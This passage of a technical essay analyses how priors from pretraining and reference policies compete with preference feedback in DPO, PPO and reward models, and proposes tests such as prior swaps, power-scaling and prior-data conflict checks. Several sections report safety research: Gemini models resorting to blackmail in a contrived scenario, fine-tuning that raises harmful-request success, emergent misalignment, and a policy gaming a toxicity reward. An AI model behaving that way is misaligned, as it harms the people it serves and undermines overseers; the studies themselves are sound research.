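| Llama 3B after WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| After Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| After Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The DPO results are the best evidence that the standard comparisons were uninformative. After training on WildChat, Llama answered at least 86% of the abortion questions neutrally. DPO then raised the share of supporting answers by 84 percentage points with one set of labels and the share of opposing answers by 90 points with the other. The 9,453 comparisons overrode the prior once they clearly contradicted it, although the dataset that had produced the prior was 27 times as large.

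Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as amplifying stances the model already leans towards and moving it only partway towards opposing ones. On immigration, for example, Llama gained 53 percentage points of support in one condition and 46 points of opposition in the other. Averaged over all topics, the pattern holds for Qwen but not for Llama. Equal effects can also look unequal when measured in percentage points. If training adds 3 to the log-odds of a stance, one that starts at 30% rises to 90%, while one that starts at 2% rises to only 29%. Any soft prior produces such partial movement, which doesn't mean that training gave the opposing labels less weight.

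The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, but the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.05. At the optimum, a reward gap of 1 would then change the log-odds by 20, more than four times what it takes to overturn odds of 99 to 1. Since one stance won every comparison, the reward model should have learned a substantial gap. If it did, training must have stopped far short of the optimum. One likely reason is the learning rate, which was 20 times smaller for PPO and SimPO than for DPO.

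The same difference complicates the explanation for SimPO, which changed the model less than DPO did even though it has no reference policy. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by the required margin. But under SimPO's loss, a pair that has just reached the margin still gets half the maximum gradient weight, and changing the margin made little difference in their tests.

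PPO can also be slow because it learns only from answers the model produces. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* shows this in a simplified policy without a KL penalty, where the push on answer y is proportional to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

If one of two answers earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, the log-odds change 25 times as fast when the better answer has a probability of 50% as when it has 1%. This may help explain why PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model towards opposition. Opposing answers were apparently more common in that model, since DPO training in favour of support reduced their share by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 1 point for Llama after WildChat. But rarity can't explain every case. At least 40% of Llama's answers on climate change were supportive after WildChat, yet PPO training in favour of support added only 5 points.

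The paper reports the same changes for Llama and Qwen in the Alpaca setting. This is almost certainly a copying error, so it's unclear which model the results describe. If they are correct for either model, they contradict the paper's general conclusion that PPO preserves the stances from supervised fine-tuning.

### The effect of β in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β for the smaller Llama model. With PPO, a large β kept the model near its starting stances and a smaller one allowed more movement, as the formula predicts. For DPO, they state the opposite, that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference policy, and cite a sweep over three topics as confirmation.

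This description reverses the effect of β on DPO's optimum. The printed loss is the standard one, in which lowering β weakens the reference policy's influence. Liu and colleagues' results fit that reading, since their policy followed the labels more closely at smaller values of β.

A short training run could still move the model further at a larger β. DPO pushes x upwards with strength β × σ(−βx), where x is how far the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen since training began.

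| Movement so far, x | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

In DPO, a larger β pushes the model harder at first but much less later. Common optimisers also rescale the training steps, which removes much of the early advantage. If a larger β moved the model further in a sweep, the result would therefore reflect the speed of early training. A developer who raised β to make DPO follow its feedback more fully would strengthen the prior in the long run.

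### Real preference data that changed values

Ordinary preference datasets can change a model's values too, if the chosen and rejected answers differ in the right way. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its training. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO, so DPO undid some of the earlier training. The researchers could also use the model's internal activations on the preference data to predict how DPO would change values without running it, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. This too suggests that whether preference training changes values depends more on the content of the comparisons than on a general limit of the method.

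*Where Do LLM Values Come From* likewise found significant changes in Olmo's values during both instruction fine-tuning and DPO, and smaller ones during reinforcement learning. A judge scored answers to questions on which two values conflict, and a Bradley–Terry model then ranked the values. The ranking shows which values rose relative to others but not how many answers changed, so these results aren't directly comparable with the stance percentages in *Value Drifts*.

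A model can also learn something other than a value from comparisons in which the values differ. *Deep Value Benchmark* tests models on choices in which each value is always paired with a surface feature, such as justice with informal language and avoiding harm with formal language, and then swaps the pairings. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. Like the robot that mistook a preference about distance for one about height, these models attributed the choices to the wrong feature. To correct a value with comparisons, a developer therefore has to vary style independently of that value.

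### Honesty and kindness under different feedback

The eight policies that Murthy and colleagues trained offer a milder test, in which two feedback datasets pull a model in different directions. Each question describes a person who privately rates someone's cake, poem or presentation from one to five stars and then has to comment on it. The model picks one of eight comments. The researchers explain its choices with a formula from research on human politeness:

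utility = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression.

The first term in the utility function rewards a comment for conveying the true rating, the second for making the listener feel good, and the third for showing the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers assume that the model picks comments with higher utility more often, and they infer the weights of the terms from its choices.

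The feedback had the expected effect on both base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information and Llama a higher weight on impression, whichever dataset and method the researchers used. The two models responded to the same feedback but did not converge, much like the reward models that Christian and colleagues built on different base models.

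Two learners with different priors and the same limited evidence would behave this way, so the result doesn't show that the gap is permanent. Each model trained on the comparisons only once. Before that, the researchers had fine-tuned it on the chosen answers from the same dataset, so some of the feedback's influence came before the stage they measured. Under PPO, the balance that the speaker projects, where 1 is pure information and 0 is pure kindness, did converge, ending near 0.7 in all four combinations of base model and dataset. Under DPO, Qwen's balance stayed close to 1.

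### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Engels and others, reports a related finding for commercial models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and how often they cheated at a programming task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts.

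The post shows that later training changed these properties little, but not that the training was aimed at changing them. In the comments, one reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may simply be weak, and another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining, which the experiment doesn't separate from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini.

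A sequel, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, tested how firmly such traits are fixed. Two of them were doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, varying the source of the answers. The traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, so pretraining had not fixed them.

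A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, hardly depended on the source of the answers. Gemini trained on Olmo's data still expressed more distress than Olmo trained on the same data, so pretraining probably contributed to the trait.

The researchers then replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's only on the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. The confusion about dates disappeared. When they deleted those prompts instead, almost nothing changed. They saw the same pattern with blackmail when they replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or deleted the prompts. Deleting examples leaves the model to generalise from its remaining training, whereas replacing them gives it evidence for a different behaviour. A developer who filters out bad examples may therefore leave the prior as strong as before.

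### The argument that pretraining resists alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason to expect earlier training to win. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict a dataset amounts to learning to compress it. They treat pretraining data, alignment data and any later fine-tuning data as one pool, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

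pooled probability = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

The paper uses this and an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset to derive that a small amount of new data worsens the fit to the alignment data about n₁/n₂ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens (n₁) and alignment used 100 million (n₂), the ratio is 100,000. The paper calls this effect elasticity and compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least.

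The pooling assumption is the weak point because developers train on these datasets one after another, and recent data count for much more than their size would suggest. If the pretraining and alignment data disagreed about the same prompts, pooling would give the alignment data a weight of 1 in 100,000, and they would scarcely affect the answers. Yet training on WildChat changed Llama's stance on immigration within a tenth of a training run.

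Ji and colleagues also ran two experiments. The first tested resistance, a tendency of pretrained models to keep their original behaviour. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into thirds, saved the model after each third, and collected answers from each saved version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 in this direction and 0.202 in the other.

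A lower loss doesn't show that a prior is pulling the model back, because the two directions use different answers as targets. The expected loss on a set of answers is

entropy of the answers + KL(source of the answers ‖ model).

The entropy of a set of answers measures how unpredictable they are, and a model's average loss on them can't go below it. If the earlier version's answers have an entropy of 0.15, the later version's have 0.19, and the KL divergence is 0.01 in both directions, the losses are 0.16 and 0.20. These are close to the reported figures, yet they involve no resistance. The earliest saved version had also been trained on a third of the fine-tuning data, so going back to it isn't a return to the pretrained model. A better test would subtract the entropy from each loss and include a third target that is equally far away but that the model has never passed through.

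The second experiment tests rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return quickly to its pretrained behaviour. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first but lower after the negative examples. Their scores fell fast and then levelled off, and the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

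A fast fall that levels off is common in any training, since a model learns most from examples it predicts badly. The crossing is harder to explain, because in ordinary Bayesian updating more positive evidence should make a belief harder to reverse. But the model could learn the bad behaviour from the negative examples, so the experiment can't show whether it was returning to its pretraining behaviour or learning what the new data contained.

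### Drift towards the pretrained model

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a fairer test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples and measured the resulting models' KL divergence from both the pretrained and the safety-trained versions. They chose the examples by gradient size, which indicates how strongly an example would change the model. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, which was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama before fine-tuning.

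| Model | Examples | KL, pretrained | KL, safety-trained | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

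The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This is better evidence of a pull towards pretraining than the training losses, because it measures the direction of movement, but it is still indirect. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, whereas a safety-trained model would normally write long ones, so some of the movement may reflect answer format. When Bach and colleagues checked whether these gradients pointed back towards the pretrained parameters, they found only modest correlations in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

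A KL penalty towards the safety-trained model did little to stop the drift. When Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on four tasks in sequence, harmful requests succeeded 33.5% of the time with the penalty and 36.7% without it, averaged over the four stages. Training only on examples with medium-sized gradients reduced the rate to 10.2%. The penalty probably helped little because the fine-tuning tasks contained few harmful requests, so the penalty hardly constrained how the model answered them.

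### Small datasets with broad effects

If 3,000 harmless examples can weaken safety training, earlier training doesn't always override later data. Bach and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety. In Google DeepMind's experiments, using Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) discusses a finding by Betley and others that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it broadly misaligned.

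*Side Effects of Character Training* reports that most models trained towards a written set of values acquire them, along with some unintended changes.

These results are compatible with the small effect of 61,000 standard comparisons because the examples in small, effective datasets tend to be consistent and demonstrate the new behaviour directly, while the standard comparisons mostly offered two answers with the same stance. Supervised fine-tuning also supplies the desired answer, whereas under PPO the model must first produce it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow dataset shifts a model's internal activations even on unrelated text, in the first few words of random passages, and that adding this shift makes the model write text resembling the training data.

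Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning data may also depend on the pretrained prior. Google DeepMind considers the hypothesis that a pretrained model has learned many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning selects the one most consistent with the examples. If careless advice and hostility tend to occur together in that text, a few hundred examples of careless advice could bring out both. The fine-tuning data would then override the earlier safety training, but pretraining would determine which other behaviours changed. That could explain why a few examples are enough to switch a model to a character it has already learned, while a combination of traits that is rare in the pretraining text, such as careless advice from an otherwise friendly assistant, would take more examples.

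## How to detect that the prior is deciding

A developer who looks only at a finished system can't tell whether its behaviour came from the feedback or the prior. A chatbot may give short answers because its users voted for them or because its designer assumed users would prefer them. Several tests can distinguish between these causes.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What to measure |
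|---|---|---|---|
| Prior swap | Prior, reference policy or base model | Feedback and training settings | Change in behaviour |
| Feedback swap | Labels, reversed or randomised | Prior and training settings | Change in behaviour |
| Power-scaling | Weight of the prior or the likelihood | Content of both | Movement of the posterior |
| Prior predictive check | Nothing | Prior, likelihood and feedback | How improbable the feedback was under the prior |
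| Scoring on disagreements | Nothing | Trained model and comparisons | Accuracy where people and the reference policy disagree |
| Controlled response pairs | One feature of a response | The rest of the response | How often the model and people prefer the version with the feature |

### Swapping the prior or the feedback

In the writing-assistant example, the designer's prior had a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and 16 ratings averaged −1. The table shows the estimate when the designer reverses the prior, the ratings or both.

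| | Ratings average −1 | Ratings average +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean +1 | +0.22 | +1.00 |
| Prior mean −1 | −1.00 | −0.22 |

The sign of the estimate always matches the prior, so the prior decides whether the assistant writes formally. Reversing the ratings still moves the estimate by 0.78, while reversing the prior moves it by 1.22. A tester who recorded only whether the assistant wrote formally would conclude that the ratings did nothing, so it's best to record the estimate as well. With 100 ratings, the sign would follow the ratings instead.

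For a neural network, swapping the prior means training again from a different starting point, as Christian and colleagues did with Gemma and Llama. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a stricter version, in which two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 learned from the same recorded responses and the same random rewards, so the feedback contained no information. One checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more. Because the responses and rewards were identical, the difference had to come from the checkpoints.

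Bhatia and colleagues did a feedback swap by using two sets of opposite labels, which moved Llama's stances much further under DPO than under PPO. Kim and Kim's collapsed encoder failed a similar test, because reversing all of a user's comparisons did not change its output.

Random labels are also a useful control. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and others found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate even when its rewards were random or incorrect, and Wu and others attributed such gains to test material the model had memorised in pretraining. A developer who trained the model only with correct rewards would have credited those rewards with the whole improvement. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Shao and others left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Such details can shift the scores of Qwen's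 maths models before training, so some of the gain may reflect formatting. The two arms of a swap therefore need the same prompts and baseline, as well as repeated runs, because two training runs can differ by chance.

Swapping the prior can't reveal an assumption that both priors share. If reward models built on Gemma and Llama agree, the feedback may have determined the result, or both base models may have learned the same thing from similar text. Reversing the feedback can miss a structural assumption. If the woman who wanted cups kept away from her had made the opposite choices, the robot's weight on lowness would have been −1.05 instead of 1.05. The robot responds fully to her feedback but attributes it to the wrong feature. Reversing the feedback can also give a false positive, because if users are evenly split, reversing their votes changes nothing even though the prior hasn't overridden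 their feedback.

### Power-scaling

Reversing a prior is a drastic change, and retraining is expensive. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, make a small change instead. They raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1, which gives two altered posteriors:

prior scaled: p(r)^α × p(D | r)

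likelihood scaled: p(r) × p(D | r)^α

Raising the prior or the likelihood to a power above 1 strengthens it, and a power below 1 weakens it. Squaring the likelihood has the same effect as counting every rating twice. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power α changes its standard deviation from s to s/√α.

Anyone who already has samples from the original posterior, such as those PolicyWalk draws, can get the altered posteriors without running the inference again. Each sampled reward gets a weight equal to the altered posterior divided by the original one, which simplifies to

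p(r)^(α−1) for the prior, or p(D | r)^(α−1) for the likelihood.

This works only for small changes, because with large ones a few samples can carry nearly all the weight. The published method uses α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01 and calculates

sensitivity = (d(1.01) + d(1/1.01)) / (2 × log₂ 1.01),

where d(α) is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the original and altered posteriors. The division converts the result into a change per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a Gaussian posterior, that corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations, or the standard deviation changing by 30%, when α changes by a factor of two.

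The next table applies this guide to the writing assistant, with a prior mean of +1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. Each entry shows how far the mean moved, in posterior standard deviations, and how much the standard deviation changed.

| Prior and ratings | Prior's weight halved | Likelihood's weight halved |
|---|---|---|
| Prior SD 0.2, 16 ratings averaging −1 | −2.2, +20% | +1.9, +11% |
| Prior SD 0.2, 2 ratings averaging +0.8 | −0.1, +36% | 0.0, +2% |
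| Prior SD 2, 16 ratings averaging −1 | −0.1, 0% | +0.1, +40% |

In the first row, the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, which pull the mean in opposite directions because the prior and the data conflict. In the second row, only the prior matters, because two ratings contain little information. In the third, only the likelihood matters, which is what a designer usually wants from a default prior.

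A very strong prior can make a conflict look like a shortage of data. If the designer's standard deviation were 0.01, halving the likelihood's weight would move the mean by only 0.16 standard deviations. The test would then classify the ratings as uninformative, although all 16 together clearly contradict the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues saw this when they simulated a prior that conflicted more and more with the data. Sensitivity to the prior kept rising, but sensitivity to the likelihood fell once the prior began to dominate. A "weak data" result is therefore a reason to look at the data separately.

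In an example with real data, a regression model predicts body fat from 13 measurements. Every coefficient had the same Gaussian prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates all looked reasonable. But the coefficient for wrist size had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient's prior sensitivity exceeded 0.03. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a useful wrist coefficient has to be larger in magnitude, and the prior was pulling it toward zero. Scaling the priors to the data moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86 and removed the sensitivity to the prior. A robot's designer could make the same mistake by measuring one feature in centimetres and another in metres and giving both weights the same prior.

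Power-scaling can't detect a hard restriction, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also has no effect on a uniform prior, and it never moves a prior's peak. Kallioinen and colleagues say that a model isn't necessarily sound just because it triggers no warning. They also advise against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop, since a designer who chose a prior deliberately may have good reason to keep it.

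### Changing β without retraining

Developers can run much the same test on a policy trained with a KL penalty. The reward appears in the formula for the best policy as exp(r(y)/β), and raising this to the power α gives exp(α × r(y)/β). This is the same as changing the penalty weight from β to β/α, so halving β doubles the weight of the evidence.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to try other values of β without training again. Logits are the numbers that a model converts into next-token probabilities. At each token, their method combines the logits of the two models:

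new logits = a × trained model's logits + (1 − a) × reference model's logits.

Setting the mixing weight a (λ in the paper) to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 2 approximates a model trained at half the β. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed, but the mixtures behaved much like models retrained from scratch.

In the earlier example with reference odds of 99 to 1 against answer B, training at β = 0.5 raises B's log-odds from −4.6 to −2.4. Doubling the reward's weight (a = 2) raises them to −0.2, which gives B a probability of 45%. B, the majority's answer, overtakes A when the reward has slightly more than twice its current weight, at about a = 2.1.

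The mixture corresponds to another β only if training reached its optimum. If a PPO run stopped early, a larger a exaggerates whatever the run changed. A larger a also gives more weight to everything in the reward model's scores, including what that model inherited from its own base model. Very large values can ruin the text. In one example about making a fake credit card, the trained model warned against the crime, but at a = 10 the warning became partly incoherent.

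### How surprising the feedback is

The term p(D) in Bayes' rule drops out when a system compares two rewards, but it is useful for testing the prior. It is the probability of the feedback according to the designer's assumptions, before anyone has collected it:

p(D) = Σ p(D | r) × p(r).

*Sampling inference, Bayes' inference and robustness in the advancement of learning* (Box, 1980) describes learning as a cycle of estimation and criticism, and examines using predictive distributions for the criticism. If the actual feedback lies far out in the tail of the predictive distribution, at least one assumption is doubtful.

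Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, narrow this down to a test of the prior. They use only the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity, since they prove that the rest has the same distribution whatever the prior is. For ratings with known Gaussian noise, the informative part is the average. With a prior mean of m, a prior standard deviation of s and a noise standard deviation of τ, the p-value is

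p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|ȳ − m| / √(s² + τ²/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. This is the probability of an average at least as far from m as the one observed.

For the writing assistant with a noise of 1, a single rating of −1 gives p = 0.05. Two ratings that average −1 give 0.007, four give 0.0002, and sixteen give about four in ten billion. The estimate doesn't reach zero until the 25th rating, so this check detects the conflict long before the ratings overcome the prior.

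Evans and Moshonov also give an example with yes-or-no data, which could just as well be a user's votes for or against long answers. The prior is a Beta(5, 20) distribution, which expects about a fifth of the votes to favor long answers. If one of ten votes does, p = 0.74, and if nine do, p = 0.0001.

They recommend first testing the model of how people produce feedback, because the second check is meaningless if that model is wrong. For a robot, Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate can do this, since it falls when no allowed reward fits the feedback. If the writing assistant's designer had assumed a noise of 10, sixteen ratings averaging −1 would be unremarkable (p = 0.43), and the estimate would stay at +0.99. The prior would override the ratings, but the p-value is too high to signal a problem. Comparing the actual spread of the ratings with the assumed noise would reveal the mistake.

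The p-value can also be tiny when the prior no longer matters. After 1,000 ratings, the estimate is −0.95 and the assistant writes informally, but p is still practically zero because the designer's guess was far off. Evans and Moshonov therefore suggest comparing the conclusion with the one an uninformative prior would give, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter.

Designers can always avoid a small p-value by choosing a vaguer prior, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that this introduces a bias of its own. The p-value also depends on how designers summarise the data. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this weakness by measuring how far the posterior moves from the prior. Running many such checks adds less than it seems to. Penn (2026) notes that the five measures of conflict in *bayprior*,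 a software package for clinical trials, all depend on the same distance between prior and data. Penn also reports that 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other priors.

### Scoring the disagreements separately

A developer can compare the probabilities a reference policy gives two responses to check whether it ranks them the way people do. This check works even though a base model has no written p(r) from which to calculate a p-value. Suppose the reference policy agrees with people on 900 of 1,000 held-out comparisons and disagrees on the other 100. A trained model that scores 95% on the first group and 30% on the second still gets 885 comparisons right, or 88.5% overall.

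| Model | 900 agreements | 100 disagreements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference policy | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Trained model | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Another trained model | 90% | 70% | 88.0% |

The overall score ranks the model that learned nothing first and the model that most often follows people against the reference policy last, so it is a misleading measure of whether feedback had an effect. Only the 100 cases where people and the reference policy disagree show whether feedback can overcome the prior.

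Wrong labels are concentrated among the disagreements, so a low score there isn't always a failure. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and the reference policy ranks 944 of the 1,000 pairs as people really would. The policy and the labels then disagree on about 100 pairs, 47 because the label is wrong and 53 because the policy is. A model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would score only 53% on these pairs. Asking three new raters about each one and taking the majority would require 300 judgements and remove nearly all the labelling mistakes.

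*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models tested did so on fewer than 60% of pairs, and DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, using the reference model's probabilities, the share of raters who preferred each response, and a range of values for β. This helps separate the effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting model from the effect of imperfect training. For Zephyr 7B, the ideal accuracy was 90% to 100% depending on β, with a median of 99%, but actual accuracy was 42%. At the median, the penalty accounts for only one point of the shortfall from 100%. The rest comes from training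 that stopped short of its optimum or didn't carry over to these pairs.

Length explains some of the gap, because longer responses have lower probabilities. After correcting for length, Zephyr's accuracy was 54% and the median ideal accuracy was 98%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend this accuracy as a measure of quality. It rose and fell with how often judges preferred the model's answers, but only while the model stayed close to its reference model.

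### Inferring the reward from a trained model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer which rewards could explain a trained model's behaviour. They used RLHF to train small language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier in place of human raters. For each prompt, they paired continuations from the model before and after training, and treated the trained model's as preferred. From these pairs they inferred a posterior over reward weights, using a Gaussian prior centred on zero and the Bradley–Terry model. The reward features were fixed numbers from a language model's internal states.

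Bou and colleagues updated this posterior in five rounds. For Llama 3.2 1B, it predicted 76.0% of pairs correctly after one round and 75.2% after all five, but it became much narrower. Its log-determinant, which measures its volume, fell from −196 to −897. When they trained a new policy on the average reward from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier had.

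The spread of the posterior also helped identify outputs from prompts to which the researchers had added irrelevant keywords. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier applied to the outputs scored 0.55 to 0.58. An overseer can therefore learn from such a posterior where not to trust the inferred reward.

This method has a prior of its own, which needs the same checks. A narrow posterior can still be wrong, since the writing assistant's posterior narrows with every rating even when the ratings contradict the prior. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into rounds doesn't change the final posterior. If the single round and the five rounds used the same data, the extra narrowing came from the approximation. The prior may also still have a large influence. Llama 3.2 1B's internal state has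 2,048 numbers. If each is a feature and the prior variance was 1, a log-determinant of −897 means the typical weight kept about 65% of its prior variance. Repeating the inference with a wider prior, or power-scaling the existing one, would show how much the conclusions depend on the prior.

The pairs also limit the method to finding what training changed. If training leaves one of the model's opinions unchanged, both continuations will reflect it, and their difference will contain no information about it. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that their tests used a classifier instead of people.

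### Controlled response pairs

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a reward model will want to know whether it came from the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the side effects of rewriting for an effect of the feature. The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements on each pair.

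In one test, four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, had all learned from the same set of comparisons. Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

Tracing the source of a preference requires comparing these results with the training labels. If both the labels and the reward model favour a feature, the model probably learned the preference from feedback. If the labels don't favour it, the preference may come from the base model. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response contained a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The labels are therefore a clear source of the preference for lists, and people preferred lists about as often in the controlled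 pairs.

Vagueness is a better candidate for a preference inherited from the base models. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the controlled pairs, yet the reward models preferred vague answers far more often than people did. This doesn't prove the base models are responsible, because vague answers may share some other feature with the answers people chose, such as covering more points.

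Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in the labels, but their measure exaggerates the effect because it counts only how often the response with the feature scores higher. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference for lists exactly would score a list 0.64 higher than an otherwise identical response, and so would pick the list in every such pair. A rate near 90% is therefore compatible with accurate learning. Converting the score gap to a probability would allow a fair comparison with the labels.

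The results are averages over the four reward models, so they don't show whether Gemma and Llama differ. Reporting them by base model would turn the experiment into a prior swap. It would also help to measure each base model's preference on the same pairs before training, and to train on labels in which the feature wins exactly half the time. If a base model prefers jargon before such training and the reward model built from it still does afterward, the preference did not come from the labels on jargon.

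After further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The correction overshot for two features, raising disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Success with this method shows that labels can change a preference, but not where the preference came from.

### Evidence that the prior is wrong

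These tests can all show that the prior is deciding, but not that it is wrong. When the short-answers chatbot still gives short answers after three votes in a row for long ones, swapping the prior changes its behaviour, and a prior predictive check gives p = 0.02. Both results are the same whether 1% or half of users want long answers, so neither shows whether the chatbot is right to keep its answers short.

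To test the prior, the designer needs evidence that isn't interpreted using that prior. The designer could pick 20 of the users who voted this way, give them both kinds of answer for a week, and ask which they want to keep. About four of the 20 will choose long answers if the 99 to 1 prior is accurate, and about 19 will if half of all users want them. For a base model's opinions, the designer could survey a representative sample of the people the system serves. For questions with a correct answer, the designer could check against that answer.

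The assumed error rate needs separate evidence. Showing people the same pair twice reveals how often they contradict themselves, but it doesn't detect a consistent bias. Xing's rater, who picks the concise answer because it is quicker to check, will pick it both times. Giving some raters more time, or paying them to check every claim, would show whether their choices change.

Another language model is a poor substitute for these people because it has its own prior. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial models used as judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to check whether a reward model overvalues flattery might conclude that it doesn't.

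## How much feedback is enough

A designer who finds that a wrong prior is determining a system's behaviour will probably want to collect more feedback. If the prior is a soft belief, a simple formula gives the number of comparisons needed to overturn it. Other priors change only in response to particular kinds of feedback, or not at all.

### The expected number of comparisons

Suppose a user votes for long answers with probability p, while the hypothesis that the prior favours predicts a probability of q. On average, each vote adds the KL divergence between the two predictions to the log-odds for the true hypothesis:

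KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The true hypothesis starts behind by the prior log-odds, so it draws level after about

n = prior log-odds / KL(p ‖ q)

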